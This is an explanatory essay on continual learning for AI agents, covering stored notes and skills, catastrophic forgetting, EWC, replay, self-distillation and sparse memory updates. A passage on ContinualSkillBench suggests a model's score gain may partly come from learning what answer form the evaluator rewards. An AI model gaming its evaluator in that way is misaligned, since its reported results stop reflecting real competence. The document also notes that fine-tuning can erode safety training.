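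### Evidence that would decide the matter

Settling the dispute would require a comparison that the published cases lack. Researchers could deploy three copies of one model in similar firms with the same computing budget. One copy would keep its weights frozen and write notes, a developer would retrain the second every three months, and the third would update its weights every day. If the copy with notes did as well as the others after a year, including on kinds of work new to it, Patel's claim that learning has to return to the weights would look wrong for that job.

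The test also needs a copy that learns every day for six months and then stops. If it performs as well as the daily learner over the next six months, the live training was useful but didn't have to continue. If it performs worse, and its notes can't make up the difference, there is a much stronger case for never stopping. Lyft could have tested something close to this by switching between live and frozen estimates of drivers' earnings, as it switched between its old and new systems.

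Repeating the experiment with larger models would test Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis more directly. If larger frozen models close the gap with models that keep learning, the jobs in the test are small enough for a good model to master. If the gap stays as wide at every size, the hypothesis fits the results better.

*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes artificial environments in which extra capacity would never bring diminishing returns and the best agent of any finite size would never stop learning. Such environments would be good for comparing methods of continual learning, but they couldn't show whether bookkeeping requires continual learning, because their designers would build in the need for it. To find that out, the firm has to compare a learning assistant with a frozen one on its own invoices.

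## Learning through context, notes and stored skills

The cheapest way for the firm's assistant to learn is to save its lessons as text or programs and leave its weights frozen. This needs no training run, and new lessons don't overwrite old ones, as changes to shared weights can. The owner can read and edit every lesson, but an intruder who gains access to the files can do the same.

### One lesson from start to finish

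Suppose the firm starts buying paper from a supplier in Germany.

1. **Attempt.** The assistant records an invoice for €1,000 as £860. The bank later takes £872 to pay it, and the assistant leaves the £12 difference unexplained.
2. **Get feedback.** The bookkeeper posts the £12 to "exchange losses" and explains that the pound fell between the two dates.
3. **Write the lesson.** "Post £12 to exchange losses for the paper supplier" would be too narrow. The assistant writes "If an invoice is in a foreign currency, post any difference to exchange gains or losses."
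4. **Store it.** The harness files the note under "foreign payments that don't match".
5. **Find it.** In August, the bank takes £431 for a Swiss software invoice that the assistant recorded as £440. The assistant searches its notes and finds this one.
6. **Apply it.** It posts the £9 as an exchange gain.
7. **Correct it.** In October, a payment is £25 too high, but the exchange rate explains only £10. The other £15 is a bank fee. The bookkeeper objects, and the assistant changes the note to say that it should calculate the exchange difference first and treat the rest as a possible fee.

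The assistant has to write a correct lesson, find it and apply it properly, and a fault at one step can waste the work done at the others. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the lesson helps in only about half the cases where it should (0.8³ = 51%).

### Four ways to store the experience

The assistant could keep the same experience in four forms.

| Form | What the assistant keeps | Main weakness |
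| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw history in context | Everything it has read and done so far | Length and the cost of rereading |
| Written note | The rule about exchange differences | May be wrong or leave out a condition |
| Retrieved past case | The full record of the August job, which it looks up when a similar job arrives | Carries over old mistakes and irrelevant details |
| Executable skill | A program that looks up the rate and calculates the difference | Fails if something fixed in the program changes |

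In current products, "skill" usually means a written procedure, sometimes with programs attached.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared past cases with written rules. Their agents did household chores, online shopping and science experiments in simulated environments, using three language models with fixed weights. The agents built up their memories on training tasks and then attempted tasks they hadn't seen. These are the averages over the nine combinations of model and environment:

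| What the agent kept | Success on new tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 41% |
| Rules and summaries | 49% |
| Past cases and rules together | 49% |
| Past cases | 54% |
| Past cases, plus temporary guidance | 60% |

The agent in the last row can use its past cases to write guidance for the current task, and it discards the guidance afterwards. The score with permanent rules may be lower because a rule can leave out the conditions under which it worked, while the full case still contains them. The last-row agent also learned from past results when to write guidance and what kind, so its 60% doesn't come from discarding guidance alone.

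*Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) compared agents given stored skills with agents given full records of earlier workflows. The agents with skills misapplied or ignored the guidance in 10.0% of cases, against 0.4% for those with workflow records. However, the agents with workflow records ran out of time or budget in 10.6% of cases, against 4.4% for those with skills.

### Voyager's library

Skill libraries for language-model agents go back to *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 proposes a task, such as making a stone shovel, and writes a program to do it. The harness runs the program and returns any error messages, along with reports from the game such as "I cannot make stick because I need: 2 more planks". GPT-4 then revises the program. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete, and if it is, the harness adds the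 program to the library. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

The harness converts a description of each program into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For a new task, it embeds a rough plan and the current state of the game, then retrieves the five programs with the closest embeddings. New programs can call old ones, so a program for making a shovel can use an existing one for collecting wood.

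To test the library, the team put Voyager in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, three times each. Voyager completed all 12 attempts, in about 19 rounds of prompting on average. Without the library it completed 11, in about 30 rounds. So the library cut the number of rounds by about a third, but GPT-4 could nearly always complete the tasks without it. The library made more difference to AutoGPT, a weaker agent design, which completed four of its 12 attempts with the library and none without it.

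### How good are the skills that agents write?

In *SkillLearnBench*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared model-written skills with human-written ones on 20 tasks, including filling in court forms and checking software for security problems. A model wrote skills for each task from a description and one example. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used those skills on every version of each task, 100 versions in total.

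The agent passed 10.17% of the tests without skills and 74.50% with human-written ones. The best generated skills brought it to 38.83%, which closes about 45% of the gap:

(38.83 − 10.17) ÷ (74.50 − 10.17) = 0.45

This figure comes from the best of 24 combinations of four methods and six models. The method that did best on average had the model try out its skills and revise them once, and it closed only about a third of the gap. The gap is also wider than it would be in ordinary work, because the team chose tasks that the agent usually failed without a skill.

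In the method behind the 45%, the model skips the cycle and writes the skills in a single pass, without attempting the task or getting feedback. The score therefore measures how well a model can write instructions in advance. Feedback added surprisingly little, with one round of self-revision averaging 31.1% over the six models, against 30.4% for the single pass.

A smaller test, with one model and one category of task, allowed up to four rounds. Accuracy rose briefly and then fell sharply when the model revised its skills using only its own review of its attempts, but kept rising when it could question a teacher with access to the human-written skills. This suggests that the bookkeeper's corrections would be more useful than the assistant's own reflections. But in the main test, which had fewer rounds, the teacher method averaged only 27.5%, so the evidence for outside feedback is mixed.

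The generated skills worked about as well on new versions of a task as on the original example, so they weren't too specific to it. More often, they lacked an essential part of the method. Nearly all contained only prose, whereas about a third of the human-written skills came with scripts or other tools.

### Keeping the history instead

Saving skills may not be worth the effort if the agent can reread its earlier work and the feedback on it. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sequences of 100 tasks in subjects such as law and finance, ordered roughly from easy to hard. The agent started afresh on every task in one condition, kept its earlier work and the evaluator's feedback in context in a second, and could also write and revise skills in a third.

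Averaged across two models, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7, and three subjects, the scores were 0.469, 0.585 and 0.582 on a scale from 0 to 1. Experience clearly helped, but maintaining a skill library added nothing on average. Agents with skills gave more exactly correct short answers in five of six comparisons, while agents with only the history did better on open-ended answers in five of six. The firm might therefore want a stored procedure for filling in a tax form with a fixed layout, but not for working out why it is short of cash every March.

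Some of the gain may come from learning what the evaluator rewards. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex's score on short exact answers rose from 32% to 86%, with or without a skill library. The model may have learned some medicine from the feedback, but it may also have learned what form of answer gets full marks.

GPT-4o, the weaker model, stored more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often. Guan and colleagues think GPT-4o saved fragments of individual tasks instead of combining them into general procedures. In the firm, that would mean one skill for German paper and another for Swiss software, but none for exchange rates in general.

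### Phronix and the repeated exam

In *Phronix*, Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gain on 30 software repair tasks. Their system records what an agent does, turns the useful parts into programs and written skills, and checks these automatically before storing them.

| Model | Without Phronix | Empty store at the start | Store from earlier runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
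| GPT-5.4 | 29% | 67% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27% | 74% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65% | 88% | 89% |

The last column is weaker evidence of learning than it looks, because those agents were repeating the same 30 tasks that had filled the store. It is as if the assistant reconciled June's accounts, saved its methods and then reconciled June again. Devarajan and colleagues describe the solutions as "replayed rather than searched for again". The result therefore shows reliable recall, but it is little evidence of how the agent would do on a new task, such as reconciling July's accounts.

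The middle column is better evidence of learning because the agents hadn't seen the tasks before, and their work on early tasks could help with later ones. However, Phronix allowed up to five attempts per task, while the figures without it come from single attempts. If every task were equally hard, an agent that succeeds on 29% of attempts would solve 64% of tasks within three independent attempts (1 − 0.71³) without learning anything. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which lowers that figure, but extra attempts could still explain much of the rise to 67%.

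A fairer test would fill the store from one set of tasks, use it on different tasks from the same software projects, and allow every agent the same number of attempts.

Recall is still useful when a job recurs. With a full store, Phronix used about 0.4 million tokens per task, less than a third of what a single attempt used without it. In a separate case, an agent had to install a program that records how other software reads and writes files. The agent without Phronix worked out that the installation needed one extra setting, but replaced the whole set of build tools instead of adding that setting. Phronix had saved a program from an earlier run that added the setting.

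Phronix stores this step as a program because the setting is the same every time on that computer. It uses a written skill to choose which parts of the software to monitor, because that takes judgement. The assistant could split its lesson the same way, into a program that calculates exchange differences and a note on how to recognise a bank fee.

### Why a longer context runs out

Plain history worked well across 100 tasks, but it becomes expensive as it grows. If each task added 10,000 tokens and the model read its whole context once per task, it would read 10,000 + 20,000 + … + 1,000,000 tokens over 100 tasks, or about 50 million. If it instead read only the current task and 2,000 tokens of notes each time, the total would be 1.2 million. Providers charge less for text the model has recently processed, which reduces the difference in price.

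Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continual Learning in Transition* that context has a hard limit, its maximum length, and a lower soft limit, because models attend unevenly to different parts of a long text. Doubling the length therefore doesn't double the information they can use. Summarizing the context can also lose information. For example, if a summary records that the assistant waits a day before matching the printer's payments but omits the reason, a later session might remove the delay to improve the procedure.

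They conclude that lasting abilities have to move into external memory or the weights as tasks get longer. The argument shows that adding context eventually stops being useful, but it doesn't establish when that happens for a particular job. A small firm could reach that point much later than a large one.

### Failing to find the right skill

When lessons are stored outside the context, the agent has to find the right one. *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a 2026 survey, reports a test in which agents chose the right skill 96–98% of the time from libraries of 16 to 32 skills. Their accuracy fell to 78% with 128 skills and 64% with 256.

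Agents often fail to look for a skill. *Skill-Use* (2026) found that the main drop came when the library grew from one skill to ten, with little change from ten to 30. It also found that in most failures with larger libraries, the agent used no skill. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) found the same pattern, and largely restored the use of skills by hiding the descriptions of irrelevant ones. A harness can do this by choosing a short list of skills before the agent starts, but the list may leave out a skill the agent needs later.

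The search can also rely on the wrong information. In an example from *SkillAny* (2026), an agent had to set the homepage link on a user's profile, and its library contained a skill for doing that. But the agent was on a page that listed projects, so the search returned skills for browsing projects. Searching by the plan as well as the current page, as Voyager does, might have found the right skill.

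### Wrong and outdated lessons

A lesson the agent does find may be wrong. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent whose notes contained the false belief that it had to build a tower by throwing blocks rather than placing them. When the researchers erased this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers.

Deleting the note may not be enough. Suppose the assistant followed its original exchange-rate rule for months and posted dozens of bank fees as exchange losses. After the owner deletes the rule, the assistant could read those records, see a consistent pattern and write the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this "error reproduction". They found links between earlier and later rules that fit this explanation but don't prove it. Their temporary guidance reduces the risk but can't remove it, because the mistaken records remain.

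Checking lessons before storing them can filter out most of the wrong ones. In *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), 80% of the candidate lessons were correct, and the system stored a lesson only if it passed two checks. Out of 100 lessons, this would keep about 66 of the 80 correct ones and 2 or 3 of the 20 wrong ones. In the cases the researchers selected, when an agent had already retrieved a wrong lesson, correcting it worked better than removing it.

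A lesson can also be right when the agent writes it and become wrong later. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents whose earlier experience was out of date. They succeeded 46% of the time when they had done the earlier task themselves, but 88% when the researchers had written a history of it that included checking the stored result. The agents copied the check, with 84% checking their first change after the written history, compared with only 30% after their own earlier task. The firm could therefore protect itself by having the assistant reread the ledger after each entry. Tests that use tidy, hand-written histories can also hide most of the problem.

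Programs go out of date when a value written into them changes. If the assistant's program contains the exchange rate of 0.86 from its first invoice, it will give wrong answers as soon as the rate moves. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) found the same fault in an agent's scripts for puzzle games. The only repair that worked was making the fixed value an input that the agent had to supply each time.

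### Does this count as learning?

The assistant wouldn't have learned about exchange rates by the standard in Transformer, which counts only changes to the weights, but it would have by the standard in *Continual Learning Exam*. Hou and colleagues take a position in between. They think improvements to the harness do part of the job of continual learning, but a person usually makes those improvements, so the system isn't learning from its own experience. They accept Voyager as continual learning because it writes its own library. By that standard, a rule that the bookkeeper types into the notes wouldn't count, but the same rule would if the assistant worked it out.

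They also argue that skills in a harness transfer less easily than skills in weights. AutoGPT's gain from Voyager's library is a partial counterexample, although both agents used GPT-4 in the same game. Devarajan and colleagues report from experience, but haven't measured, that skills transfer less cleanly between model families because each family responds best to different instructions.

If notes count as learning, then the learner is the model together with its notes. Deleting a file then removes what the assistant had learned and stored there, and copying the file to a second assistant transfers that learning in seconds. Replacing the model could also destroy a skill, even if every note is kept.

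If only changes to weights counted as learning, an assistant that kept notes could improve at new work every month for a year without learning anything. If a developer then trained the notes into the weights, that would count as learning, even if the assistant did the job no better. Hou and colleagues describe a system, SKILL0, that does this with skills, first building a library of them and then training them into the model.

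The better argument for updating weights is that some skills are hard to put into words. The year-long trial described earlier, in which one copy of a model keeps notes and others update their weights, could test this if it included tasks that need such skills. As of November 2026, nobody had compared notes with weight updates on recurring tasks, according to *Continual-ARC* (2026).

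## Updating the weights without losing earlier skills

A bookkeeper can often tell that an invoice looks wrong without being able to say why, so a note can't pass the skill on to the assistant. A developer could instead train the assistant on several hundred of the bookkeeper's past decisions. But this training would adjust weights that also help the assistant calculate sales tax and write polite reminders, and it could become worse at both, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

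### Forgetting with only two weights

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1, such as 3 + 1, until it answered them all correctly. Then they trained it on the sums that include a 2. After one round of the new sums, it could no longer answer the old ones properly. McCloskey and Cohen tried changing the number of units, changing the learning rate and freezing some of the weights, but none of these changes fixed the problem satisfactorily. In another experiment, a network easily learned two lists of paired items when trained on both together, but lost the first list when trained on one after the other.

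A model with two weights is enough to show why this happens:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Let x₁ = 1 mean that an invoice has arrived and x₂ = 1 mean that a credit note cancels it. A prediction of 1 means "pay" and 0 means "don't pay". There are two tasks:

- Task A is an ordinary invoice, with input (1, 0) and target 1.
- Task B is a cancelled invoice, with input (1, 1) and target 0.

Both weights start at 0. Training on task A changes only w₁, because x₂ is 0, and leaves the weights at (1, 0). The model now wrongly predicts 1 for task B. Training on task B alone lowers both weights equally, because both inputs are 1, and stops at (0.5, −0.5), where the prediction is 0. But the model's output for an ordinary invoice has fallen from 1 to 0.5, which no longer indicates whether to pay.

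The model had enough capacity for both tasks, since weights of (1, −1) solve them perfectly. However, any pair of weights that adds up to 0 solves task B equally well, so gradient descent stopped at the nearest such pair instead of the one that also solves task A.

### Rehearsing old examples

The simplest remedy is **replay**, which means training on old examples along with the new ones. Suppose that after task B the developer returns to task A and keeps alternating between the two. The weights move from (0.5, −0.5) to (1, −0.5) and then to (0.75, −0.75). After successive rounds of task B, the answer for an ordinary invoice is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The error halves each time, and the weights approach (1, −1). In practice, developers usually mix old and new examples in the same batch.

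Replaying every old example greatly increases the amount of training. Suppose the firm collects 1,000 new examples a month. Training only on the new ones takes 12,000 examples over a year, while also replaying all the old ones every month takes 78,000. If the developer replays only 250 old examples a month, the total falls to 14,750, but by December those 250 have to represent 11 earlier months, with about 23 examples from each.

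Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection about language models in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. Developers train these models in several rounds, so the rehearsal has to preserve general knowledge, the ability to follow instructions and whatever else each round added. The old data may also be unavailable. A firm that downloads a model often doesn't get the text its developer trained it on, and may have had to delete some of its own customers' records. The old model can generate examples to rehearse instead, but they will contain its mistakes.

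Still, replaying a small amount of earlier training data can greatly reduce forgetting. Hou and colleagues describe a study that continued the pretraining of models with 405 million and 10 billion parameters on new text. It raised the learning rate again at the start and mixed in a little of the original text, and the models lost almost none of their performance on the original text. This is encouraging for teaching models new subjects, but the study didn't test whether an agent keeps its skills after practising a different job.

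### Protecting the weights that matter

If the old data are gone, a developer can try to protect the weights that the old task relied on. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a well-known way to do this in 2017, called **elastic weight consolidation** (EWC). While the model learns task B, training minimises

loss = error on task B + (λ/2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ × (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight wᵢ after training on task A, and λ (lambda) sets how strong the penalty is. Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions on task A are to that weight. If the error is half the squared difference between prediction and target, Fᵢ in our model is the average of xᵢ² over task A's inputs.

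Task A's input was (1, 0), so F is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second. The loss on task B is therefore

½(w₁ + w₂)² + (λ/2)(w₁ − 1)²

Both terms are zero at (1, −1), so training reaches the solution to both tasks without using task A's data again. This works for any λ above 0.

EWC succeeds here because task A depended on one weight and left the other free. Suppose instead that the first task has input (1, 1) and target 2, which the model learns as (1, 1). The second has input (1, 0) and target 0. Both weights mattered to the first task, so F is 1 for each, and with λ = 1 the loss is

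½w₁² + ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)²

This is lowest at (0.5, 1). The model then answers 1.5 on the first task instead of 2, and 0.5 on the second instead of 0. It fails both, although (0, 2) solves both. Changing λ only moves the error from one task to the other, and the two errors always add up to 1.

The first task required the weights to add up to 2, but the penalty pulls each weight toward its old value. With the full Fisher information matrix, which also records how the weights work together, training would reach (0, 2). But that matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, about 5 × 10¹⁹ for a model with 7 billion weights, so EWC normally keeps only the diagonal, which has one number per weight.

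Another group of methods in the survey by Hou and colleagues restricts the direction of each update. In our model, the developer could record the first task's input and remove any part of a later update that would change the answer to it. In the original example, only w₂ can then change, so training on task B goes straight from (1, 0) to (1, −1). This method also solves the harder example, by lowering w₁ and raising w₂ by the same amount until the weights reach (0, 2). But after two such tasks, a model with two weights has no direction left in which to learn a third. A large network has many more directions, though the ones that matter for an old task can shift as the network changes.

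A developer can also give each task its own small module and freeze the rest of the weights. This prevents training on one task from overwriting the skills learned for another, but something then has to choose the right module for each task.

### When nobody announces a new task

EWC records the weights and calculates their importance when a task ends, so it needs to be told when that happens. In *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath (2019) point out that the data can change with no clear boundary, even within a single reinforcement learning task. As an agent improves, it stops getting into the situations that its early mistakes caused, and it can forget how to handle them. For example, an assistant that stops making wrong matches may gradually lose the ability to undo one.

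One method connects the agent's policy to a chain of hidden copies, each changing more slowly than the one before. The fastest copies reflect what the agent has learned recently, while the slowest preserve how it behaved long ago. Each copy pulls its neighbours towards its own behaviour, so the old behaviour continues to influence the current policy.

The team trained simulated bodies to move, switching between two similar tasks every million steps for 20 million steps. In the hardest pair, which used a humanoid body, standard methods never learned both tasks, but the agent with hidden copies kept improving at both. The networks were tiny, with two layers of 64 units. The method used seven hidden networks, and storing and training seven extra copies of a large language model would take a lot of memory and compute.

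The method compares the copies by the actions they would take. An earlier version compared their weights, but the size of a change in weights can be a poor guide to its effect on behaviour, because some weights matter much more than others. Comparing behaviour also turned out to be useful for language models.

### What language models lose

A language model can forget things its developer doesn't think to check. Hou and colleagues report that, in tests with a benchmark called TRACE, training on a series of new tasks weakened models' general ability, instruction following and safety training. So if the firm trains its assistant to spot odd invoices, the assistant might also become more willing to pay them.

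The survey also describes work on "spurious forgetting", in which a model still has the knowledge but scores lower because it no longer applies it to the task correctly. This loss is recoverable, and freezing the network's bottom layers largely prevented it.

The evidence on whether larger models forget less is mixed. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) lists a 2023 study by Luo and colleagues among those suggesting that forgetting shrinks with size. Hou and colleagues cite the same study for the opposite result, that forgetting got worse between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. In *RL's Razor*'s own test of models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the larger ones started out better, but all three lost much of their general ability in becoming highly accurate at chemistry questions.

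### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Those three models learned by supervised fine-tuning, which means copying recorded answers. The main experiment in *RL's Razor* compared this with reinforcement learning. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter language model, Qwen 2.5, on maths, chemistry and the use of software tools in separate runs, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

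Researchers trained dozens of models with different settings so that they could compare ones that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left older abilities almost unchanged as the models improved at the new task, whereas supervised fine-tuning consistently weakened some of them. In maths, even a small gain from supervised fine-tuning caused a sharp loss of older abilities.

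The explanation in *RL's Razor* is that a task often has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to what the model already does. Suppose the assistant can correctly record a credit note as either a negative invoice or a separate entry. Before training, it uses a negative invoice 45% of the time, a separate entry 5% and a wrong method 50%. Reinforcement learning with a reward that accepts either correct method will, in the ideal case, raise them in proportion, to 90% and 10%. If the recorded examples all use separate entries, supervised fine-tuning will push that method to 100%. Both kinds of training make the assistant always right, but supervised fine-tuning changes its behavior much more.

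The **KL divergence** puts a number on the change:

KL(new, old) = Σ new probability × ln(new probability ÷ old probability)

The divergence from the starting policy is ln 2, or about 0.7, for the first assistant and ln 20, or about 3.0, for the second. The paper proves that, under simplifying assumptions, policy gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges on whichever perfect policy diverges least from the starting one.

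To check whether the divergence predicts forgetting, the team used a task small enough to train about 500 times with each method. They first trained a network on pictures of digits and clothing, then trained it to tell odd digits from even ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit. The divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing (with old and new swapped in the divergence; the version above explained 93%). In the language models, the figure was 71%.

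Other measures did worse. The distance the weights had moved, weighted by Fisher information as in EWC, explained only 58%. The team also found evidence against the theory that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes fewer weights. Many of the changes had been too small for the computer's number format to record. With a more precise format, the changes were no longer sparse, and the model performed just as well.

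Supervised fine-tuning can also stay close to the old policy if the training answers are chosen well. In the digit task, the team could calculate the ideal labels, and a network trained on them forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. For a language model, a developer can get some of the same benefit by repeatedly having the current model attempt each task and training it on its correct answers. In the chemistry test, this did about as well as full reinforcement learning, which also trains on the wrong answers. However, the method requires a model that already gets some answers right and a way to check which ones are right.

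*RL's Razor* doesn't explain why a large change on the new task damages old skills, and Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal say they don't know whether the relationship holds for the largest models. Each run had only one new task, so the experiments also can't show what happens after twenty.

### Learning from examples without copying them

The firm has recordings of its bookkeeper, but it may have no reliable way to score the assistant's own attempts. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, describe a way to get some of the benefits of reinforcement learning from recordings alone. It uses the model's ability to learn from its context:

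1. The model attempts a task without help. In this role it is the "student".
2. A second copy, the "teacher", sees the same task plus an expert's answer. It gives the probabilities it would assign to each next token in the student's attempt.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights then move slightly towards the student's, and the process repeats.

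This resembles DAgger, in which an expert corrects the learner in the situations its own actions lead to. Here the teacher makes the corrections, so the bookkeeper needs to provide only one good answer for each task. The teacher also tends to solve the task in its own way instead of copying the expert's words. On the tool-use task, the model got 42% right without examples, while the teacher got 100% right. The teacher also stayed much closer to the original model than a model fine-tuned on the expert's answers did.

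The team tested this on Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The scores for older abilities below are averages over the same kinds of general benchmarks as in *RL's Razor*. The average before training was 65.5%.

| New task | Score before | Fine-tuning: new task / older abilities | Self-distillation: new task / older abilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry | 32.1% | 66.2% / 53.4% | 70.2% / 64.5% |
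| Tool use | 42.9% | 63.2% / 56.0% | 70.6% / 65.4% |
| Medicine | 30.1% | 35.5% / 60.2% | 40.2% / 65.4% |

In another experiment, one model learned the three skills one after another. It kept each skill while learning the next when trained with self-distillation, but with ordinary fine-tuning, its performance on a skill dropped soon after training moved to the next one.

Self-distillation can also preserve a habit that the recordings don't show. The team took a different 7-billion-parameter model, which reasons at length before it answers, and trained it on medical questions with only short answers. Fine-tuning shortened its reasoning and cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation kept most of the reasoning and raised accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7%. This matters to the firm because the ledger records what the bookkeeper decided but rarely why.

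For new facts, giving a model notes may still work as well as updating its weights. The team trained a model on articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after its original training. With the team's method, the model answered 89% of the questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after fine-tuning. But a model that had not been trained on the articles scored 91% when it was given the right one with each question, though a real search would sometimes find the wrong article.

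Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and about four times as long. It did worse than fine-tuning in a 3-billion-parameter model, which wasn't good enough at learning from its context. It did better by 4 points at 7 billion parameters and by 7 points at 14 billion. The student sometimes picked up the habit of using phrases such as "Based on the text..." when it had been given no text. Some forgetting also remained, as the table shows.

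### When the teacher makes things worse

A closely related method, SDPO, did much worse over a longer sequence of tasks. In SDPO, the teacher receives feedback or a solution instead of an expert's demonstration. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared it with GRPO, a policy gradient method that scores each attempt against the average of its group. The models were trained on maths, science, tool use and programming, in that order.

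SDPO learned faster than GRPO at first. After the maths stage it scored 56.4% on a set of competition problems, against 44.7% for GRPO and 32.7% before any training. But after all four stages, with a teacher whose weights stayed fixed, SDPO had fallen back to 34.4% in maths and scored only 9.9% in tool use, where the untrained model had scored 48.9%. When the teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student at each step, the model's scores collapsed after the third stage and stayed near zero. GRPO finished above the untrained model in every category.

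A feedback loop between teacher and student may explain the collapse. SDPO corrects every token, so it can train the student in an irrelevant habit along with the right answer. A teacher that updates quickly then acquires the habit from the student and reinforces it. A fixed teacher avoids this loop, but its corrections become outdated. The best compromise in the maths tests was to replace the teacher with the current student every ten steps and keep it fixed in between.

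Wang and colleagues also connect their result to *RL's Razor*. If a teacher is given a solution that records the credit note as a separate entry, it favours separate entries, even though a negative invoice is just as correct. Learning from this teacher moves the student further from its old behaviour than necessary, even though the student generates its own attempts. Wang and colleagues prove that whenever a teacher favours one correct solution over another in this way, the divergence exceeds the minimum needed for the same success rate.

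This shows that training on a model's own attempts isn't enough to prevent forgetting. It doesn't refute the results on self-distillation from demonstrations, because SDPO gives its teacher different information and the two studies used different tasks. But it makes the success over three skills look less reliable, since SDPO's maths score had looked excellent after one skill.

In separate tests on one subject at a time, SDPO often improved tasks very close to the training subject and tasks very far from it, but did the most damage to tasks in between. If the same applies to bookkeeping, training on British sales tax might harm the assistant's handling of German sales tax more than its letters to late payers, so a developer should check moderately related skills first.

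After maths training with SDPO, the score on logic puzzles fell from 81.6% to 74.5%. The team used little compute to recover about two-thirds of this loss, bringing the score back to 79.4%. They kept only the 16 largest components of the change to each weight matrix, at half strength. This gave up about a quarter of the gain on the competition problems.

### Changing only a few memory slots

Another approach gives new facts their own place in the network. Lin and colleagues replaced part of one layer in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory of a million slots, each holding a list of trainable numbers. For each token, the model looks up only the most relevant slots, from a few dozen to about a hundred. But some slots help with nearly everything, such as grammar, so updating every slot the model uses would still cause forgetting.

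The method therefore borrows a formula from search engines, which use it to find the words that distinguish one document from others:

score of a slot = share of lookups in this batch × ln[ ÷ (background batches that use the slot + 1)]

The background is 1,000 batches of ordinary text. Suppose two slots each receive 2% of the lookups while the model reads about a new supplier. If 999 background batches also use the first slot, its score is 0.02 × ln(1,001/1,000), or about 0.00002. If only 9 background batches use the second slot, its score is 0.02 × ln(1,001/10), or about 0.09. Training changes only the highest-scoring slots.

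The team taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, filling each batch with reworded copies of one fact, and changed only 500 slots at each step. They measured forgetting on a separate set of general questions.

| Method | Fall in score on general questions |
| --- | --- |
| Training all the weights | 89% |
| LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices | 71% |
| Training selected memory slots | 11% |

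The sparse method learned at least as many of the new facts as the other two. It also forgot less in a second test, where the model read 1,824 Wikipedia passages in sequence. Part of its advantage came from a simpler optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), but it still forgot less when all the methods used the same optimiser.

This is a much longer sequence than the three or four skills in the self-distillation studies, but learning a fact is a smaller change than learning to use software. These results don't show that 500 slots could hold the bookkeeper's ability to spot a suspicious invoice. The original model also had its memory from the start of training. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to existing models and again reports little forgetting, while full fine-tuning badly damaged the model's reasoning.

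### Models that train themselves

In all these methods, a developer decides what the model should study. In 2025, Adam Zweiger and colleagues introduced self-adapting language models, which instead write their own training material. Given a passage, the model writes out facts that follow from it and trains on them. Reinforcement learning then rewards material that leads to better answers later. A 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered 47% of questions about a passage it could no longer see, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passage alone. But when the model studied several passages in turn, its answers about the earlier ones got worse.

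Nested Learning, a proposal from Google researchers the same year, treats a network as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. New information can enter the parts that change often without immediately disturbing the parts that rarely change. This is similar to the chain of hidden copies in policy consolidation, except that the different speeds are within one network. The main language tests used models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, and good scores on them don't show that a deployed agent could keep learning for months.

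**Test-time training** changes some of a model's weights while it works on a problem. In a 2024 study of Chollet's ARC puzzles, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues made extra practice examples from each puzzle's demonstrations and used them to train a small add-on for that puzzle alone. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 53% of a public set this way. Because each add-on served only one puzzle, learning a second puzzle couldn't damage what the model had learned from the first, but the model also didn't accumulate learning from puzzle to puzzle. If the assistant kept its add-on from one invoice to the next, forgetting would become a problem again.

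### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also keep its old skills but become worse at learning new ones, which researchers call **loss of plasticity**. Testers detect forgetting by returning to an old task, but to detect loss of plasticity they compare how well the experienced network and a fresh network of the same design learn a new task.

One cause is easy to see in a common kind of unit, which outputs either its weighted input or zero, whichever is larger:

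output = max(0, wx + b)

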